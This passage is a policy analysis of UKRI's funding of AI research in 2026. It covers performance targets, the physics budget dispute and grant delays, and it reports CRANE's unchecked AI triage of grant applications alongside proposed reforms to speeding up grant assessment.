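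UKRI has since answered much of this. DSIT has given it five objectives, each with a few headline measures. Below these are about 50 yearly targets, each assigned to a named person. Chapman has promised quarterly progress reports. When the Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject in June 2026, he accepted the narrower criticism that UKRI evaluates what it funds but has not done so "in a completely consistent way".

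How much the new targets will show about AI depends on how far UKRI can influence what they measure. DSIT had earlier proposed judging UKRI's leaders on total public and private research spending and on Britain's place in two international rankings. All three measures could improve because of tax changes, or because another country did badly, even if UKRI's AI grants achieved nothing.

UKRI will track progress on the AI framework through the same system. In a written answer in March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan said UKRI would use a regularly updated delivery plan, a quarterly scorecard and an annual review. Parliament would be informed through UKRI's annual report and answers to MPs' questions, and Narayan promised no separate report on AI. Since the framework has no numerical targets for 2031, UKRI could report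 that it had carried out every planned action without showing whether British AI research had improved.

Onwurah complained in February that Chapman had not provided a baseline for the new buckets, which makes it harder to tell whether the reorganisation has helped. She suggested using a language model to sort the old grants by purpose. That might work for many of them, but the Public Accounts Committee had found that about 15% of UKRI's grants lacked a full description, and some of the other descriptions were poor. UKRI is loading its records into a new public database and had entered about 90% by July. The database should make it easier to count AI grants before and after the change.

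The government has faced the same criticism over its regional innovation policies. Wired-Gov's *Government agrees to improve tracking of regional innovation* (2026) reported that the Commons committee said gaps in the data made those policies "impossible" to evaluate. In its reply, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Flying Blind* (2026), the government agreed it needed better data but said it had to weigh the benefit against the cost and the burden on researchers and businesses. This concern is fair for small grants but less persuasive for an AI programme costing hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

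The headline figures for individual AI schemes are mostly counts of what the money pays for, such as 20 new Turing AI Fellows or training for about 900 doctoral students. Chapman told the Lords committee that the number of people trained is an input and that he wanted UKRI to focus on results. The reviews of the Alan Turing Institute went further and judged quality, management and value for money, but they did not estimate what other researchers would have achieved with the same funds.

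UKRI could test some schemes more directly. It funds roughly one application in five and keeps records of the rest, which Chapman admitted it could use more. An evaluator could compare the research, companies and careers of Turing AI Fellows over several years with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. The two groups would have started with similar records, so a large gap later would suggest that the fellowship made a difference. But with only a few dozen fellows, chance could hide or exaggerate the effect. The doctoral centres have enough students for a firmer answer, although universities choose the students, so the evaluator would also need the universities' admissions records. Hubs are harder to assess this way because there are only nine, each working on a different subject.

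### The complaint from physics

Many physicists think UKRI is spending too much on priorities such as AI at their expense. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds particle physics and astronomy, had a budget of £835 million in 2025–26 and will have £842 million in 2029–30. UKRI's two AI budget lines will more than double between 2026–27 and 2029–30.

STFC's budget is set to rise from £835 million in 2025–26 to £842 million in 2029–30, but if prices rise by 2% a year, it will buy about 7% less. Chapman calls the budget "flat, not cut", which is correct in cash terms. STFC's costs were also rising because of electricity prices and exchange rates, and Chapman admitted that it had started more projects than it could afford. Long before making a decision, UKRI alarmed physicists by asking them to plan for cuts of 20% or even 30%.

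In April 2026 Chapman and Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied by letter to the claim that AI was gaining funding at the expense of physics. They wrote that the £1.6 billion for AI and £1 billion for quantum technology "were not tensioned against" STFC's programme in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, which is funded mainly from the budget for curiosity-driven research. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear and UKRI CEO* (2026) summarises the letter, in which they also admitted that STFC had made a mistake by missing an international deadline for offering jobs to young particle theorists.

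Their reply rules out a direct transfer from physics to AI, but not a trade-off. UKRI had £38.6 billion to divide, and the money it allocated to AI could have gone to curiosity-driven research. Chapman told the Lords Science and Technology Committee that UKRI's board advises ministers on the split, and that the minister and the Treasury approve it. That decision could favour one field over another even if nobody compared an AI project with a telescope. Draft minutes of a December 2025 STFC meeting added to the suspicion by indicating that money was moving from discovery to applied research, but Chapman said this was an official's error.

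The final settlement, in July, was milder than physicists had feared. Chapman said that funding for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics would fall by 2.7% over four years, and UKRI promised to keep the number of postdoctoral researchers at its 2025–26 level. He also argued that physics as a whole was gaining because more money was going into quantum physics, though that does little for astronomers. The Jodrell Bank observatory lost £2.8 million in funding and warned that it might have to close, according to Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026). Banks (2026), in *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, reported that the cuts had ended several significant international projects. In November physicists and astronomers were still warning of a "spiral of decline" in universities, according to Times Higher Education's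 *UKRI’s ‘move fast and break things’ attitude ‘damaging system’* (2026).

Without comparable estimates of return, neither UKRI nor physicists can show whether the extra money for AI would achieve more there or in physics. Since Chapman doubts that such estimates would be reliable for discovery research, the choice will remain largely a matter of judgement. UKRI has shown that it can adjust the balance. To soften the cuts, it found £135 million over three years by asking the other research councils, including EPSRC, to defer projects. Some AI research may therefore also be delayed, although Chapman did not say which projects would be affected.

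## Are grants too slow and bureaucratic?

Delay, the time from submission to award, is a separate problem from burden, the work of applying, reviewing and reporting. A funder can take months to decide on a short form, or demand a lot of paperwork and decide within weeks. Reducing one problem can make the other worse. If a funder asks everyone for a short outline and only the strongest applicants for a full proposal, most applicants write less, but the winners have to wait through two rounds.

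Chapman told the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 14 July 2026 that UKRI takes a median of 189 days from submission to award, which he called "just too slow" for many fast-moving fields. In a strategy published the day before, UKRI promised to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports that applicant-led grants took a median of 195 days in 2025–26, against a target of 90, and themed calls took 127 days, against a target of 60. Chapman's figure is consistent with a median across all grants. These figures cover the whole of UKRI, so EPSRC's AI grants could be quicker or slower.

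### Where the time and effort go

For a standard EPSRC grant, the researcher writes a proposal, and the university approves the costs and submits it. EPSRC staff check that it follows the rules and then look for outside experts willing to review it. The applicant replies to the reviews, a panel of researchers ranks the competing proposals, and EPSRC funds those at the top until the money runs out. The university then accepts the award and hires staff. The 189 days do not include the "many months" that Chapman said applicants spend preparing, or the time it takes to hire people afterwards.

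Chapman did not break the 189 days down by stage, but he said that finding reviewers takes a lot of time. A UKRI pilot supports this. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, so staff did not have to search for outside reviewers, and the time from deadline to decision fell by 53% to 65%. The same reduction on every grant would bring the median down to between 66 and 89 days, enough to meet the 2031 target. But applicants can review each other only when many of them apply at once, and EPSRC accepts applications for its standard grants at any time. It would have to collect them into batches, so the earliest applicants in each batch would wait longest.

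UKRI receives about 16,000 applications a year and funds roughly one in five. If each application took 20 working days to write, researchers would spend 100 working days on applications for every grant awarded, excluding reviewers' time. Unlike faster decisions, a higher success rate would reduce that total, but it requires a bigger budget, smaller grants or fewer applications.

Reporting adds to the burden, even for small awards. CRANE (2026), an EPSRC-funded cybersecurity research network, issued a call for proposals in June 2026 that offered grants as small as £10,000 for projects of up to nine months. Applicants for that amount had to submit an expression of interest, a proposal of up to 1,500 words, a financial summary and a letter from their university. Winners would have to submit brief monthly updates, a final report and then a yearly questionnaire on the project's impact for up to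 five years. Public funders need some of this information, and the Public Accounts Committee has criticised UKRI for knowing too little about what its funding achieves, but up to five years of questionnaires still seems excessive for a £10,000 project.

Ministers have known about the burden for years. In 2022 Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, completed a review of research bureaucracy for the government. He urged funders to experiment with ways to reduce the work of applying, such as requesting full details only from applicants with a good chance of success. According to Salmon's *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026), UKRI then commissioned a large study of peer review, which reported in December 2023. UKRI did not announce a general reform of grant assessment until September 2026, four years after Tickell's review.

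### Why delay may matter more in AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures the length of a task, usually in software, by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of about 3.3 in 189 days, or about 6.2 months (2^(6.2/3.6) ≈ 3.3).

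Suppose a team applies for a grant to study how people can check an AI agent's work on tasks that take a programmer eight hours. By the time UKRI makes the award, the best models can manage tasks that take about 26 hours. The team can still run its experiments, but the results will apply to a much easier problem than the one users now face.

| Type of grant | Median wait, 2025–26 | Growth in AI task length during the wait | Target wait | Growth at the target |
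|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-led | 195 days | 3.4 times | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| Themed call | 127 days | 2.2 times | 60 days | 1.5 times |

(The growth figures assume that METR's rate stays constant.)

However, much more will change during a project than during the wait for funding. A three-year grant spans ten doublings, which would multiply the task length by about a thousand if the trend held. This isn't a forecast, but it suggests that an AI team might gain more from being allowed to change its plans halfway through than from receiving an award three months sooner. UKRI's strategy includes more reviews of ongoing projects to decide whether continued support is the best use of public money. Those reviews would help AI researchers if UKRI used them to let teams change direction as well as to stop funding.

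Foundational work goes out of date more slowly. A proof explaining why a learning method works will still be correct in three years, so a six-month wait for a grant may do little harm beyond the delay itself. But a good young researcher may take a job at a company instead of waiting. The case for faster grants is strongest for work that depends on current models, such as testing their safety, and weaker for much of the mathematics that EPSRC funds.

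### Two AI calls

EPSRC's timetables suggest it can move much faster than it used to. It had shortlisted outline bids for the AI hubs by May 2023, and the awards were public in February 2024, nine months later. Bidders for the fundamental AI research labs had to complete an initial survey by March 2026, and *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported the winners on 23 June, about three months later. The real difference was probably larger, because the nine months for the hubs exclude the time spent writing and judging outlines.

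Announcement dates are an imperfect guide to when a funder made its decision, and EPSRC had to choose nine hubs but only two labs. It has also committed only part of the labs' money so far. An assessment due in February 2027 on the original timetable will decide the rest, so EPSRC will have taken about 11 months to settle the full sum. Starting with a smaller award is a sensible way to get research going quickly in a fast-moving field, but the labs must prepare for another assessment within months of starting and can't yet promise new staff long-term jobs.

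### UKRI's remedies

Applications to 12 research funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications to UKRI had grown by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Generative AI makes proposals easier to write, but Salmon also points to tighter finances, which put researchers under more pressure to win grants. If applications to UKRI rose by another 57% and it made the same number of awards, its success rate would fall from one in five to about one in eight.

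In September UKRI announced eight measures to speed up decisions and reduce the burden, starting in October. One is to limit applications where it expects too many. It has already allowed each organisation only one lead bid in a call for doctoral training, and in another call it based the limits on the number of research staff. Limits save reviewers time, but universities then have to run their own contests to choose which bids to submit. According to the study of peer review that UKRI commissioned, universities may be less experienced at this, and the extra step could introduce bias. A cap of one bid would also disadvantage a university with several strong AI groups.

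Another way to limit applications is to refuse resubmissions, as the Natural Environment Research Council has done. The objection is that researchers can't use reviewers' comments to improve a good idea and try again. UKRI replied that repeated resubmissions put pressure on assessors and have little chance of success (Grove, *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*).

UKRI also wants larger and longer grants in its budget for government priorities, which includes most of its dedicated AI money. That would mean fewer competitions, but losing one would matter more. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, said bigger is not always better in the humanities and social sciences. Couch (2026), in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, asked which researchers would be "squeezed out in the middle". The same concern applies to AI theorists, who may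 need only a small team and a few years.

UKRI staff could reject more weak proposals before expert review. Chapman said that their first check "knocks out almost nothing" because it covers only whether a proposal follows the rules, whereas journals may reject up to 70% of papers without sending them to reviewers. But staff can't be specialists in every subject, and an unusual idea may look weak to someone outside the field. Chapman described very novel proposals that some reviewers consider revolutionary and others too risky. If a member of staff rejected such a proposal at the start, the reviewers who would have supported it would never see it.

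Review by fellow applicants has the best evidence of saving time. But the reviewers are competing for the same money, so they have a reason to mark each other down. It also moves work from outside experts to applicants, most of whom will get nothing in return. Interviews, which UKRI plans to use for higher-risk awards, can test whether applicants understand a proposal that AI may have helped to write. But they add a stage, and may favour people who speak well over those with better ideas.

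The evidence for AI-assisted assessment is mixed. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six models score 2,267 applications to EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council, and compared their scores with human ones using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. The best model had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, who averaged only 0.24 with each other. Its average correlation with panel members was lower, at 0.14, while panel members averaged 0.38 with each other. Yusuf concluded that the models' scores were too weak to replace a panel but might help to identify the weakest proposals. All six models were fairly small and had openly available weights, so stronger ones might do better.

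UKRI is starting cautiously, by comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. This will show how often AI agrees with past panels, but a model could agree closely by repeating their mistakes. UKRI is also funding a project to test AI in roles such as filtering out weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer, according to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*.

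Chapman told the Lords committee that UKRI would not make radical changes until it had the results of this year's experiments, most of which were due by the end of the financial year. He named trials of review by applicants, early rejection, AI and interviews. He did not mention trials of application limits or larger grants, yet UKRI decided in September to make more use of both.

### When AI rejected half the applications

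The Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE) used AI on real applicants in summer 2026. Greenberg reports in *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency* that the University of Oxford leads the network and that EPSRC gave it £6 million. CRANE's June call offered about £580,000, in grants of up to £50,000, for work on subjects such as protecting AI systems from manipulation. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September, a wait of six weeks, which is about a third of the median for UKRI's themed calls.

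Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals to CRANE before anyone had read them. CRANE had told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", but it also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would rank the applications and identify any that were not fundable. Applicants could therefore reasonably have expected a person to read every proposal.

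Academics protested, and some blamed UKRI. By 5 October CRANE had agreed to review all the applications again, including those the tool had let through, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). That was more than nine weeks after the deadline, so the attempt to save time had made the wait longer. In early December CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no result from the second review, although CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December.

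CRANE ran the selection, not UKRI. It recruited the reviewers, drew the award panel from its own leadership and advisory board, and kept the final say over awards. However, EPSRC supplied the money and gave CRANE its mission. On 10 September, Chapman had promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". That promise means less to applicants if it covers only the decisions UKRI makes itself, because networks such as CRANE also award its money. UKRI is responsible for supervising these networks, and it should tell them which decisions they may not leave to AI.

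The Spanish foundation La Caixa has used AI with a stronger safeguard. In its 2025 biomedical funding round, an AI tool marked 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed. Two people then checked the tool's choices and put 46 of the 122 back into the competition, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate than La Caixa's, but La Caixa's reviewers overruled more than a third of the rejections, which is a good reason to have people check them.

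### Fewer staff and faster decisions

Times Higher Education's *UKRI opens voluntary exit scheme as part of staff reorganisation* (2026) reported that UKRI invited staff to apply for voluntary exit in October 2026, while Chapman planned to add commercial and technology roles to address a "skills deficit". UKRI called the scheme the first phase of reforms that would bring faster decisions and said redundancies remained a last resort.

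Fewer staff could still make faster decisions if, as the pilot suggests, most of the delay comes from finding reviewers and waiting for them. Better software could also take over some routine checks. But other parts of the plan need more work from staff, including interviewing applicants and judging the quality of proposals at the start. Chapman acknowledged in July that doing more of this early judging "means having people to make those decisions". Experienced staff who know a field well would be especially useful for it, but they may find it easiest to get jobs elsewhere.

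In November the Prospect union, which represents some UKRI staff, told Chapman that it had "lost confidence" in him, citing the exit scheme and the cuts at the Science and Technology Facilities Council (Salmon, 2026, *Trade union has “lost confidence” in UKRI chief executive*). The union's warning about a permanent loss of expertise concerned the council's research facilities, so it is weak evidence about grant staff. UKRI would still take less risk by proving that the new methods save staff time before letting experienced grant staff go.
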